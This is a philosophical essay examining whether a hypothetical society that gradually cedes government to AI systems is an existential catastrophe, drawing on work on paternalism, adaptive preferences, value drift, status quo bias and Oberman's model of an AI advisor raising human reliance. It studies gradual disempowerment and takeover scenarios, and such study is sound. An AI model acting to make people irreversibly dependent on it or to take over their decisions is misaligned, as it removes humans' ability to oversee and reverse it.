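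Whether the readers should take offense would depend on context. Cornell compares two friends of a smoker who wants to quit. One, also a smoker, secretly removes the cigarettes from their luggage before a two-week fishing trip in the wilderness. The other uses no force, but tapes pictures of the smoker's children to the cigarette packs, emails photographs of ruined organs and charges the smoker triple at the pharmacy he owns. Cornell judges the second friend more harshly, although the first used more force, because constant nudging implies that the friend is generally superior to the smoker in a way that a single intervention by someone with the same weakness does not.

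By this standard, the letter would be fairly inoffensive if its writers admitted that they too had often neglected to vote, and asked their readers to consider one thing they might be missing. Dismissing the readers' whole civilization as a failure would be much more insulting, and calling their situation an "existential catastrophe" is closer to that.

Fox, by contrast, denies that paternalism carries any special insult. Overriding someone is ordinarily insulting, but people who do it out of concern for that person acknowledge that he or she matters, which softens the insult. The concern has to be for that particular person, though. An impartial utilitarian who interferes with people to raise total happiness may do them good without caring about any of them.

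This leaves people who call the example society a catastrophe with an awkward choice. If they say that life there is bad for its citizens, they contradict the citizens about their own lives, though they can say they do so out of concern. They can avoid the contradiction by saying instead that humanity has lost its potential, however well the citizens' lives are going, but then they can't claim to speak on the citizens' behalf.

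### Jayamma and adaptive preferences

Development ethicists have had to answer the charge of paternalism in practice, because some very deprived people report that they are satisfied, and governments and aid agencies must decide how much weight to give these reports. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, recounts the economist Amartya Sen's evidence from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Widows suffered more from malnutrition than widowers, but only 2.5 percent of them described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 percent of the widowers. A government that relied on these reports would have given priority to the men.

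In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a laborer in the Indian state of Kerala who spent decades carrying bricks on her head at a kiln. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Jayamma did not protest, because she took this to be how things were and saw no prospect of changing it. Nussbaum doesn't think Jayamma's acceptance made the arrangement just.

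Nussbaum starts from a list of central capabilities, the opportunities that a decent human life requires, and discounts any preference for going without one of them. Her reason for discounting Jayamma's preferences therefore has little to do with how Jayamma formed them. Begon quotes her discussion of videos that SEWA, an Indian organization of self-employed women, produced to make women more aware of their options. If the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day, Nussbaum writes, nobody would think this was progress. We approve of the change in the women's preferences because we already think that self-respect and earning a living are good.

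Nussbaum's list includes taking part in political choices. If the list is right, we can immediately discount the contentment of the example society's citizens. But Begon points out that this method risks being circular. The list is supposed to reflect agreement among people with reliable preferences, yet a preference counts as reliable only if it fits the list. Citizens who thought self-government was overrated could therefore never get it removed from the list.

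Serene Khader raises a different worry, about respect. She warns that people who treat such preferences as failures of autonomy are likely to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. An aid worker who believes that a woman's preferences are not really her own has little reason to listen to her.

Khader instead locates the problem in people's circumstances, according to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that do not favor flourishing, and we believe the person might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. She deliberately keeps the idea of flourishing vague, and wants outsiders to work out the details by deliberating with the people concerned.

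Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make. They may assume that people prefer their situation when they are only making the best of it. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV because she could lose her income and physical safety if she refused her husband. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for a lack of it.

The reviewer isn't convinced by the argument against talking about autonomy. Telling people that their preferences aren't autonomous may be disrespectful or counterproductive, but that doesn't show that the preferences are autonomous.

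By Khader's definition, it isn't clear that the citizens of the example society have adaptive preferences. They are prosperous and safe, so their conditions favor basic flourishing unless we have already decided that basic flourishing includes a say in government. Her list of mistakes is still useful for interpreting the polls. People may say they don't want decisions back because they think getting them back is impossible, or because they would like a say but not if it meant losing income. They may also be flourishing in a way that people today find hard to recognize.

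### Begon's way around paternalism

Begon tries to set some preferences aside without criticizing anyone's judgement. She calls a preference *well-being adaptive* if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, usually because they formed it irrationally. She calls it *justice adaptive* if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. A widow in 1944 who went hungry so that her children could eat may have been rational and known what was best for her in a terrible situation. But her acceptance of poor health is not evidence that widows are entitled to less health care than widowers.

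Begon calls a preference a justice adaptive preference if the person formed it without having the central capability in question. Someone who has had that capability and rejects it should be heard, even if everyone else values it. By this test, a woman who accepts poverty because her society never offered her anything else has a justice adaptive preference, while a monk who chose the same poverty from among several possible lives does not.

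If self-government is a central capability, the later generations of the example society fail the test too. They have never had a vote that counted, so their lack of interest in one is poor evidence about whether people are entitled to it. An outsider can say this without implying that the citizens are foolish or unhappy, which answers most of the charge of paternalism. But the outsider mostly wanted to show that the citizens are badly off, or even that they have suffered a catastrophe, and discounting their contentment as evidence about what they are owed shows neither.

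Begon also makes the list of central capabilities depend on what people can reasonably expect in their own time. People in the sixteenth century could not expect modern standards of health. If they had the central capabilities of their own century, their preferences were not justice adaptive, although those of equally deprived widows in 1944 were. If people in the sixtieth year can't reasonably expect to govern themselves, self-government may no longer be on the list that applies to them. A defender of the verdict could reply that these citizens could still write their own budgets and have only stopped doing so. That reply fails if the handover is irrevocable, because self-government may then be as far out of their reach as antibiotics were in the sixteenth century.

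### People who can answer back

Jayamma and Nussbaum could each be wrong about Jayamma's situation, but they could talk about it. Khader's method depends on such conversations, where outsiders can discover that they have misread a trade-off or mistaken a difference for a deprivation. Nobody today can have such a conversation with people who will be born in the fiftieth year of a handover. An outsider has to guess what they would say, and is likely to imagine people who think much like the outsider.

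Jayamma's case is also easier to judge because she worked beside men who earned more for lighter work. The comparison shows what she was denied, and almost anyone in her position could use higher pay. In the example society, no group of people has kept the control that everyone else lost, and the citizens say they don't want it.

A narrower lesson does carry over, which is that an outsider can treat the later generations as intelligent adults while pointing out that they have known only one arrangement. The usual remedy also carries over in part. Begon notes that capability theorists mostly want people to have opportunities and do not want to force people to use them. Jayamma could have turned down a promotion, and a parliament with real powers could go on approving the AI systems' budgets without amendment. But Jayamma could have taken a promotion without changing anyone else's job, whereas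 citizens can only govern themselves together. If a majority began rewriting the budget, the contented minority would have to live with the results.

### Tocqueville's guardian

Defenders of the verdict can also direct the charge of paternalism at whatever has taken control. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a new, mild kind of despotism that might arise among equal and comfortable citizens. An immense "tutelary" (guardian-like) power would provide for their security, foresee their needs and manage their most important affairs. It would resemble a parent's authority if it aimed to prepare people for adulthood, but it would keep them in permanent childhood. They would still hold elections, and would console themselves for having a guardian with the thought that they had chosen it.

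Apart from the AI systems, this is very much like the example society. If paternalism means treating adults like children, a society that manages people's affairs without giving them a say seems much more clearly paternalistic than an outsider who merely disapproves of it.

Dworkin's conditions don't fit this order neatly, however. He counts interference as paternalistic only if people interfere solely for someone's good, but nobody planned the handover in the example society. Ministers wanted better budgets and studios wanted larger audiences. Cornell's account fits better because it allows a law to be paternalistic even if the legislators who voted for it shared no motive. An order in which elections change nothing could imply that the citizens are unfit to run their country, even if no one reached that conclusion.

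But a defender who has relied on Enoch's argument can't consistently object to this implication. If a well-founded low opinion of someone's judgement doesn't wrong them, it doesn't wrong the citizens here either, since there is good evidence that the AI systems write better budgets than parliament. Turner's argument also helps the critic. Turner worries mainly that the people who run paternalistic governments may feel contempt for those they govern, and citizens might find it less humiliating to leave the budget to a machine than to a politician who despises them. The defender therefore has a better case if the complaint is about interference without consent rather than insult.

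The critic will answer that the citizens accept the arrangement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin first describes paternalism as interference against a person's will, and almost nobody in the sixtieth year objects to AI government. But his three conditions require only that the person has not consented, which is also true of someone who has neither agreed nor refused. Most of the citizens are in this position because they were born into the arrangement, and pollsters asked for their opinion of it rather than their consent.

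How much the citizens' acceptance matters depends on what would happen if they withdrew it. Suppose a majority could vote to have parliament write the budget again, and ministers would comply. Then the citizens' decision each year not to do so would be something like consent, and the AI systems would resemble an accountant whom a family keeps on because the work is good. If such a vote would change nothing, the citizens are under guardianship, and they haven't consented to it even if they are happy with it.

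## Does the judgement impose present values on future people?

A citizen in the sixtieth year of the example society could agree that nobody asked for her consent but not see why that matters. She learned to value different things from people in today's democracies, who learned to care about consent and self-government. According to the objection from imposed values, anyone who calls her world a catastrophe is only measuring it against the standards of an earlier century. This charge differs from the charge of paternalism because it doesn't depend on anyone doubting her judgement. Two equally sensible people could disagree about self-government just because they grew up a hundred years apart.

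### Strange descendants without AI

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2023 that people should expect their descendants to have alien values whether or not anyone builds AI. Human cultures can change so much that people come to live by very different beliefs and values. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. Hanson expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. If culture keeps up, a decade might bring as much cultural change as a thousand years would at current rates.

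Hanson was mainly answering people who fear that a single AI system will suddenly improve itself, take over and kill everyone because its values differ from ours. He asks why they don't fear their own descendants too. If culture changes fast enough, those descendants will live alongside us, disagree with us about what matters and have more power than we do. He argues that, even without AI, the human future was never going to be aligned with what people want today.

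He also suggests why a case like the example society looks so bad. Most people are vaguely optimistic about the future but become very uncomfortable when someone describes a distant one in plausible detail. Hanson thinks people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that followed if they had understood what was coming, and that we owe some of our progress to their ignorance. A reader who recoils from the example society may therefore be reacting to its strangeness, and might recoil just as much from an accurate description of any other society two centuries from now.

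If Hanson is right, changed values can't make the example society a catastrophe, because they would make nearly every long human future one too. But over the sixty years, the citizens' votes also stopped having any effect. Hanson's argument doesn't make that inevitable, since people with very strange values could still govern themselves according to those values. A critic can answer that one of the values that changed was caring whether votes have an effect.

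The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a related argument in January 2025, in response to Kulveit and colleagues' work on gradual disempowerment. The aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, but people don't generally think this was bad. Barnett's explanation is that the economy was growing, so individual aristocrats didn't have to become worse off as their class lost power, and that most people were not aristocrats and gained a great deal. He thinks humans could likewise lose relative power to AI systems and still live well, by owning property and trading under laws that protect them. If AI systems matter morally, their freedom to pursue their own goals would count too, as it does for children who grow up and become independent.

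British probate records, which value people's estates at death, support part of this. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses them to follow the hereditary peers. Their wealth fell substantially from the interwar years, but they remained rich. Other participants in the discussion doubted that humans would do as well. They asked what people would have left to trade once machines were better at almost everything, and whether AI systems would invest so much better that they would end up owning nearly all the capital.

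Barnett's comparison works best as an argument about values. A duke in 1800 might have called the end of his family's political power a catastrophe, and hardly anyone now thinks his opinion should have bound his descendants. But the duke's power went to other people, who gained a say in government, and his descendants kept the same say as everyone else. In the example society, citizens lose power to AI systems, and no other people gain it. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems have interests of their own. If they don't, it shows only that people can lose power and stay comfortable, which is already true in the example society.

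### Carlsmith's reply to Hanson

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by today's values if they thought them through. But he grants for the sake of argument that human values will drift until they produce a world that is worthless by our standards, even once we fully understand it. Carlsmith argues that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to exert more control over it, since an outcome isn't good just because it will happen by default.

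He also denies that influencing what future people value amounts to brainwashing them. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, and someone diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who has different values. This doesn't tamper with Sally's mind, because Sally never exists. People also don't have to fix their present opinions for all time, since they can leave room for moral progress that they would endorse on reflection.

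Even so, Carlsmith admits he still feels some discomfort about trying to control the values of future people. He thinks Hanson is right to notice this discomfort, and right that it should extend to controlling the values of AI systems.

In his next essay, Carlsmith explains why the discomfort should grow. Some writers on AI risk believe that if a very powerful system had even slightly wrong values, the future it created would be almost worthless. But people's values also differ. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future in which people lived inside machines that gave them perfect experiences. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks such a future would have lost nearly everything of value. Someone who feared every difference in values would have to distrust most other people, and even his own later self, because reading a book or falling in love might slightly change his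 values.

A difference from present values is therefore not enough to condemn a future. Carlsmith imagines a future that is worthless on reflection, whereas the example society has friendship, comfort and safety. His argument gives people a reason to prevent the example society only if they can first show that self-government is worth much more than its citizens think.

### A tie between two upbringings

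Suppose people give each of two arrangements a score out of ten. Under "control" citizens govern themselves, and under "dependence" AI systems govern them well. People score the arrangement they grew up with much more highly, and the present generation, which has to choose between the two, favours its own even more strongly.

| Who gives the score | Control | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| People raised with control | 9 | 2 |
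| People raised in dependence | 2 | 9 |
| Total for both possible later populations | 11 | 11 |
| The present generation | 10 | 2 |

The later populations' scores tie at 11 each. They still tie if we count only the people who would exist in each future, because each population gives its own arrangement a 9. Only the present generation's scores break the tie, and a critic will say that relying on them imposes present values on future people.

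One reason to count present people's preferences is that these people have a stake in the outcome. They care about what happens to their country after they die, and some desire theorists think such desires matter. But the present generation is then only one among many. If people raised in dependence gave dependence a 10 instead of a 9, each later generation would add one more point to dependence than to control. After nine such generations, dependence would lead by 92 points to 91, despite the present generation's scores. Present people's preferences are therefore a weak basis for calling the loss of control an existential catastrophe.

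It might also matter that the present generation can't avoid shaping its successors. In *Beyond Just Justice*, Makoff and Read object to treating future generations as a separate group that happens to live at a different time. They prefer to think of them as "who we will become", since earlier people create the conditions in which later people live. Parents who refused to pass on any view about self-government would still raise their children in a country where votes either counted or didn't. This is a good answer to anyone who says we should leave future people's values alone, since it shows that we can't. But it doesn't show that we should use our own scores to decide how to shape those values, because we would need a better reason for that than our own upbringing.

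A better reason for counting the present scores is that they may be correct. If a class splits evenly over the answer to a sum, the two answers are not equally good. Likewise, if the scores express judgements about which arrangement is better, one population may be right. But the scores don't show which one. The present generation needs an argument for its judgement, preferably one that people raised in dependence could follow. It also has to rule out that it merely prefers what it is used to, which Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to detect.

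### Plastic trees

In the 1970s, American lawyers and philosophers had a similar dispute about plastic trees. Officials in one county wanted trees on a strip of land where a new culvert had left only 11 to 18 inches of soil. Real trees could not survive there, so the officials put up artificial ones. Vandals tore some down.

In his 1973 *Science* article "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?", Martin Krieger argued that people learn to want rare environments, partly through advertising, and that advertising could just as well teach them to enjoy plentiful substitutes. Public policy could then encourage people to want whatever environments were cheap to provide.

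The same reasoning applies to the table of scores. If only satisfaction counts, and people's upbringing determines what satisfies them, it may be easier to change what they want than to give it to them. Instead of keeping elections meaningful, a government could raise citizens not to want meaningful elections. The law professor Laurence Tribe objected to the assumption behind this approach, that human wants are given and that a policy is good if it serves them.

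In *On Preserving the Natural Environment*, Sagoff (1974) treated Krieger's proposal as a reductio ad absurdum of the usual arguments for conservation. At the time, the US Forest Service was running a radio advertisement that praised trees for supplying oxygen, hiding city dumps and raising property values. If those are the reasons for keeping trees, people should replace trees with anything that does these things better. Sagoff describes an Oklahoma City man who got tired of trying to keep his lawn green and spent $7,000 on artificial turf and fake shrubs. His neighbors thought he was crazy, until a drought killed every lawn but his. Sagoff concludes that nothing is wrong with plastic trees in terms of comfort and cost, and that the case for real ones needs a different basis. In his view, pleasure can't justify what we do, because whether a pleasure is justified depends on what we take pleasure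 in.

A defender of self-government could say the same about the contentment of the example society. But Sagoff's essay also shows why critics worry about such judgements. His examples of plainly contemptible pleasures are prostitution, flattery and public floggings, and many readers today would dispute at least the first. Anyone confident about which pleasures are worthless is likely to include a few prejudices of their time. The love of wilderness isn't timeless either. Sagoff quotes Henry David Thoreau, who found the wilderness of Maine "savage and dreary".

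Many people still share Sagoff's reaction. Clark (2020) observes that it seems obviously deplorable to many people to leave our children a badly degraded planet. She quotes Brian Barry as one of the philosophers who seem to agree. Barry accepted that future people might learn to find satisfaction in astroturf and plastic trees, so his complaint can't be that they would be unhappy.

In his later book *The Economy of the Earth* (2007), Sagoff distinguishes ethical questions from economic ones and criticizes the use of preferences and willingness to pay as measures of value. On this approach, "we should keep the redwoods" has to be supported with reasons, and can't be settled by adding up how much people would enjoy the alternatives. The same would be true of "people should govern themselves." According to a summary in the magazine Resources, Sagoff also accuses environmental economists of paternalism,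 because they replace people's actual choices with hypothetical ones. Both sides of the argument about the example society are open to that accusation. Someone who hands over control because they predict later generations will be happy without it has also made a choice for those generations by guessing what they would prefer.

The dispute over plastic trees therefore gives us a good reason not to choose between the two futures on satisfaction alone. It doesn't show whether self-government is valuable even if nobody wants it, as a redwood might be, or only because people want it, like a lawn.

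### What earlier generations would have thought of us

History seems to support the critic. Many people in earlier centuries would have condemned today's religious freedom or women's equality, and most of us think they would have been wrong. It is hard to see why our condemnation of a future society should be more reliable.

One version of this argument is that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not manage to make us more like them, so perhaps we should not try to make our descendants more like us. But this gladness is no better as proof than the later gladness that Harman discusses. As Carlsmith points out, if we accidentally created a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we had not interfered.

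Carlsmith proposes a better test, which is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they had not controlled our values. On one traditional view, they would. Aristotle defended slavery, but on this view he would change his mind if we could explain to him why nobody is by nature another person's property. He would then see that preventing later people from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards.

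Hanson can't easily give this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us however long they reflected. In that case, their failure to control the future turned out very badly by their own standards, and it is unclear why we should follow their example.

This creates a problem for the argument from history. If someone could have explained to earlier people why they were wrong, then history shows that values can improve through argument, but that doesn't defend a change that nobody argued for. If no such explanation was possible, then our belief that they were wrong is just one more local opinion, and it can't show that our descendants' opinions will be better than ours.

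The argument still gives us a reason to be modest. People have often mistaken the customs of their time for moral truths, and the conviction that humans must run their own affairs could be another such mistake. We need some way to tell whether a change in values corrects an error or only replaces one custom with another.

### Taylor's test

The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), thinks people despair of moral argument because they expect it to work like a proof, from premises that nobody could reject. He finds it more promising to start from what the other person already accepts and show that moving from the old view to the new one is a gain. This establishes only that the new view is better than the old one, and a third view may be better still.

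Taylor takes his model from the history of science. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. Theories based on inertia explained the cannonball's motion and also why the Aristotelians had struggled with it. Nobody could give an equally convincing account of a change from inertia back to Aristotle's view.

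Taylor finds a similar pattern in the decline of cruel punishments. In the mid-eighteenth century, the authorities could torture a man to death in public for parricide. Taylor doubts that people at the time thought pain was unimportant. They believed that a terrible crime disturbed the order of the universe and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. Once people stopped believing this, they had much less reason to inflict the pain, and they could see that without adopting a new principle.

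We can sometimes tell from a change of view itself that it is a correction, because it removes a contradiction, clears up a confusion or takes account of something we had ignored. Taylor gives the example of Pete, who screams at his parents and is arrogant towards his younger siblings. Pete has a confused feeling that he is owed something more as the eldest. When he sees clearly what he has been assuming, he can't defend it and drops it. His confidence that his new view is better comes from how he reached it.

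Taylor thinks something like this happened, on a much larger scale, in the argument over the status of women. Once opponents of equality accepted that every human being matters, they had to explain why women should have a lower status, for instance by claiming that women were less capable. People could test such claims, and many turned out to be false.

In the example society, ninety citizens in a hundred want a say at first, and later only three do. Some of the ninety wanted a say because they thought that elected politicians would write better budgets than machines. They were mistaken, and could learn this from the AI systems' record. Their change of mind passes Taylor's test, and anyone who mourns the loss on their behalf is holding on to a belief that these citizens had good reason to give up.

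Others wanted a say because they thought that adults should decide together on the laws they live under, even if an expert would decide better. The fact that AI systems write excellent budgets doesn't show that this view is confused. The view could have disappeared because people stopped hearing it, or because the people who held it died. Taylor raises the same doubt about the science that preceded Galileo, when he asks whether anyone showed it to be inferior or whether its defenders "just die off". He can answer that pre-modern science could not explain the success of its rival. But someone who believes in self-government can easily explain why AI systems write better budgets without giving up that belief.

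But a change can fail the test without being a loss, as when musical fashions change without correcting any mistake. To show that the citizens have lost something, a defender of self-government would have to show that moving back towards control would correct an error of theirs. Suppose a citizen has never considered that the AI systems might one day start to govern badly and that nobody could stop them. If she thinks about this and begins to want a say, she has corrected an oversight, so her new view is an improvement by Taylor's standard. If she has already thought about it carefully and still doesn't mind, the test doesn't settle whether she has lost anything.

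The citizens could also describe the change as a correction, saying that their grandparents confused being in charge with being respected and that a few decades of good government cleared this up. Neil Levy, in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, objects that all the evidence Taylor's argument produces is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism. People who change their minds usually feel they have learned something, whichever direction they have moved in.

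Taylor partly answers this by requiring the argument to bring out something that holders of the old view can't reject once they see it. The citizens' story therefore has to convince the sixty percent who still want a say in the thirtieth year, not just their grandchildren. We don't know whether it would. Taylor concedes that reason may be unable to settle some disputes between very different cultures, and that people may lose something valuable even when an advance is real.

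### Measuring lost power without choosing people's goals

Measuring how much power people have, without deciding what they should want, may avoid part of the dispute. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) develops two relevant measures. The paper models one person who comes to rely on advice from an AI system. In one example, a driver starts by asking an assistant for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the route alone.

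In the model, a number ε (epsilon) stands for the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice. At ε = 0 the person ignores it completely, and at ε = 1 the person does whatever the system recommends. The system's own messages can raise ε over time. Oberman's disempowerment index then measures the person's loss by the goals they had at the start, written u₀:

Dis(t) = V_alone(u₀) − E[V_t(u₀)]

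The first term is how well the person could have achieved those original goals with no advisor. The second is how well they can expect to achieve them from time t onwards, given how much they now rely on the system and what it actually tells them. If the system helps them achieve their original goals, the index can be zero or negative.

The other measure doesn't single out any one set of goals. For every possible goal u, it asks how much the person could guarantee, whatever the system said:

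W(u) = max over π of min over σ of V(u, π, σ)

Here π is a plan the person might follow without using the advice, σ is a way for the system to choose its messages, and V is how well things turn out by the standard of goal u. The person picks the best plan, assuming the system will send the most damaging messages it can. Oberman defines the person's power as the collection of these guaranteed values, one for each goal. If the system can recommend anything the person could do, raising ε never increases any of these values and may reduce them.

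Oberman's smallest example shows how the measures differ. In each round, a person does either a hard task, which they value at 1, or an easy one, which they value at 0. Left alone, they would always do the hard task and score 1. Suppose the system directs 80 percent of their behavior and always recommends the easy task. They then do the hard task 20 percent of the time and average 0.2, which is a loss of 0.8 per round on the index.

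Suppose the person also comes to prefer the easy task, so that it is worth 1 to them and the hard task is worth 0. Oberman leaves such changes to future work, but the formulas can be applied to them. The person scores 1 in every round by the new goals and has lost nothing, but the loss is still 0.8 by the original goals. The guaranteed value is 0.2 under either set of goals, because the system could always start recommending whichever task the person didn't want.

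The index has an obvious weakness as a reply to the critic, since it judges later outcomes by earlier goals. That may be fair for a person who had those goals at the start, but someone born in the fiftieth year of the example society never had them. To judge that person's outcomes, we would have to use an earlier generation's goals, which is what the critic objects to.

The family of guaranteed values avoids this, because it includes the goals of the contented citizens along with everyone else's. It can record a loss of power even if people's wants have changed completely. But it often can't rank two people by their overall power. Oberman mentions a wealthy but housebound person and a poor but mobile one. Each can do things that the other can't, so neither has more power for every goal. The citizens of the example society might be in the same position compared with their ancestors, since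 they can afford far more but can't change a law. To say that they have less power overall, we would have to decide which goals matter more, and present values could easily affect that decision.

The worst-case assumption might settle the comparison. If the AI systems could take away the citizens' incomes at any time, those incomes are not guaranteed, and the citizens may have less power than their ancestors by almost any standard. But Oberman calls this assumption a "normative commitment". It comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, particularly Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, according to which people are unfree if they live at someone else's mercy, even if that person never harms them. A citizen who has lived for decades under AI systems that never took anything away might reasonably ask why she should judge her life by what they could do rather than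 by what they do.

So the second formula can describe a loss of power without relying on present values, but the claim that this loss is bad needs a further argument. The most promising one appeals to what the citizens themselves want. Suppose a citizen has no wish to govern and only wants her comfortable life to continue. She can't guarantee that it will if the AI systems could change course and nobody could stop them. She therefore has a reason to care about the loss, even if she shares none of her ancestors' ideals.

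But this gives her a reason to want security, not a say in government. If she could be certain that the systems would keep governing well forever, she would have everything she wanted. Someone who still thought she was missing something would have to believe that self-government is good for its own sake, and persuade her of it.

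## Is the judgement a product of status quo bias?

People today who think self-government is good for its own sake also live with it. Most of them would probably think differently if they had grown up in the example society. This doesn't show that they are wrong, but they may favor human control mainly because humans are in control now. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes status quo bias as the error of judging one option better than another because it is the existing one.

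In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree, a questionnaire to test for the bias. In one question, students imagined inheriting a large sum of money from a great-uncle and chose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Other students read that the great-uncle had left a portfolio with a large part already in one of these investments. They could switch at almost no cost, so they had the same four options.

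When the inheritance came as cash, 32 percent of students chose municipal bonds (9 of 28). When the money was already in municipal bonds, 47 percent did (9 of 19), and when it was in one of the other investments, only 21 percent did (19 of 92). The other three options showed smaller differences. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the 1988 questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found strong support for the bias in three of them, including the inheritance question, but little in the fourth, about the color of a car.

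Samuelson and Zeckhauser also fitted a rule to the answers from six of their questions:

SQ = 0.17 + 0.83 × N

ASQ = 0.83 × N

Here N is the share of people who choose an option when no option is the status quo, SQ is the share who choose it when it is the status quo, and ASQ is the share who choose it when another option is. If two options would split people evenly, making one of them the status quo raises its share to about 59 percent. Under the rule, the advantage is largest for options that few people would otherwise choose.

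Suppose 90 percent of people today said that human control is better than dependence on AI systems. By this rule, about 88 percent would have said so if neither were the status quo, since (0.90 − 0.17) / 0.83 is about 0.88. A bias of that size could not produce a majority that large by itself. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser expect the bias to be stronger outside the classroom, where people have lived with a choice for years and may have defended it to others. Everyone has lived under some arrangement, so we can't check this for human control by asking people who have no status quo, and we need another way to detect the bias.

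### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord developed their test for a debate about making people more intelligent. Many people think this would have bad consequences overall, even if it were safe and cheap. Nearly all of them would also think it bad to make people less intelligent. They must then believe that the present level of intelligence is so well placed that a small change either way would make things worse. In general, the test has four steps:

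1. Someone thinks that a proposed change to some parameter would have bad consequences overall.
2. We ask them about changing the same parameter in the opposite direction.
3. If they think that this would also be bad overall, they have to explain why no change to the parameter could improve our position.
4. If they can't explain it, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test relies on an argument about coincidence. If a parameter can vary continuously over a wide range, only a few of its values will be local optima, meaning points from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. It would be surprising if the present value just happened to be one of them. The test doesn't show that the present value is wrong, and Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways in which someone might defend it:

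- Evolutionary adaptation: the ratio of heart size to body size is probably about right, because natural selection would have removed worse ratios. This defense fails if the environment has changed. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce and harms them now.
- Transition costs: the United States might do better to keep its traditional units of measurement even if the metric system is superior, because switching would cost so much.
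- Risk: if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains, it is prudent to leave things alone. Uncertainty isn't enough by itself, since the surprises could be good ones.
- Person-affecting ethics: on some views, we should benefit people who will exist whatever we decide, and we have no moral reason to create different people with better lives.

Bostrom and Ord think that none of these succeeds against making people more intelligent.

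### Would more control be worse too?

The obvious parameter for the example society is the share of important decisions that people make directly. Anyone who calls that society a catastrophe thinks a much smaller share than today's would be much worse. But people already leave many decisions to something or someone else. Markets set the price of bread, central banks set interest rates, and autopilots do much of the flying on long flights. To raise the share, voters could set interest rates by monthly referendum, parliament could fix the price of bread, and pilots could fly every hour by hand. Hardly anyone who worries about losing control to AI recommends these changes.

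These people therefore seem to believe that today's amount of direct control is about right, though nobody chose it as a whole and it keeps changing. For example, Britain's finance minister set interest rates until 1997, when the Bank of England took over. Someone who thought the amount of control was right in 1996 and also thinks it is right today may have learned from experience that central banks do this well, or may approve of whatever amount they are used to.

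Some people pass the test easily because they want more control than they have. Bostrom and Ord mention the philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects to genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to what they did not choose. Sandel seems to think that parents already influence their children too much, so his view may pass. Someone who wants citizens to decide far more than they do now, at work as well as in politics, is not defending the status quo either.

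For everyone else, the four defenses are of limited help. Competition between states rewards strength, which is different from serving citizens well, so the existing mixture of control and delegation may serve citizens badly even if states with bad mixtures lost out over the centuries. Capable AI systems also change the environment in which that mixture developed. Transition costs are no great obstacle in the example society, which spread them over sixty years and got higher incomes in return. Person-affecting ethics gives reason to worry about people who still want a say during the handover but, because of the non-identity problem, little reason to worry about people born later.

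Risk is a better defense, because AI systems that govern well for sixty years might govern badly afterwards. The critic can answer with an example from Bostrom and Ord, who imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humor, and people today may be equally unable to imagine what a society run by AI systems could offer them. Anyone who defends the present amount of control by appealing to risk has to argue that the possible losses are larger or more likely than the possible gains. That argument is strongest if nobody could undo the handover.

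### Thresholds and different kinds of control

A defender can also deny believing that today's amount of control is the best one. Suppose someone scores societies out of 100 according to how many important decisions people make directly:

| Share of decisions people make directly | Score |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 50 |
| 40 percent (today) | 70 |
| 30 percent | 74 |
| None | 10 |

This person thinks that far more control would be worse and that having none would be terrible. But they also think that slightly less than today's amount would be an improvement, so they have no coincidence to explain. Bostrom and Ord allow for this in a footnote, where they say that the test tends to be less conclusive for very large changes, since it is less surprising to find a local optimum somewhere in a wide interval than in a narrow one. The change from a present-day democracy to the example society is very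 large.

However, the example society made that change in small steps, and we can apply the test to each one. In the first decade, ministers began asking AI systems for draft budgets. Anyone who objects to this, but would not want ministers to give up their economists and spreadsheets, has to explain why the present amount of help is right. A person who accepts every step has to say where the score drops from 74 to 10.

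The most natural place for the drop is the point at which people can no longer take decisions back. A parliament can change a central bank's instructions, and a pilot can switch off the autopilot. A defender who puts the drop there has a reason that doesn't depend on where we are now. But the defender must then accept that AI systems could write every budget and every law without a catastrophe, as long as people could still stop them.

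The test also depends on treating control as a single quantity that can go up or down. A parliament that hands interest rates to a central bank makes fewer decisions itself, but it may get more of what it wants, such as stable prices. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and on that definition the parliament may have gained control by delegating. Few people would say that things would be worse if humanity could set and achieve its common goals more reliably. Some would add that constitutions ought to stop majorities from achieving certain goals, but they can explain that these limits protect minorities. On this definition, most defenders of human control can pass the test.

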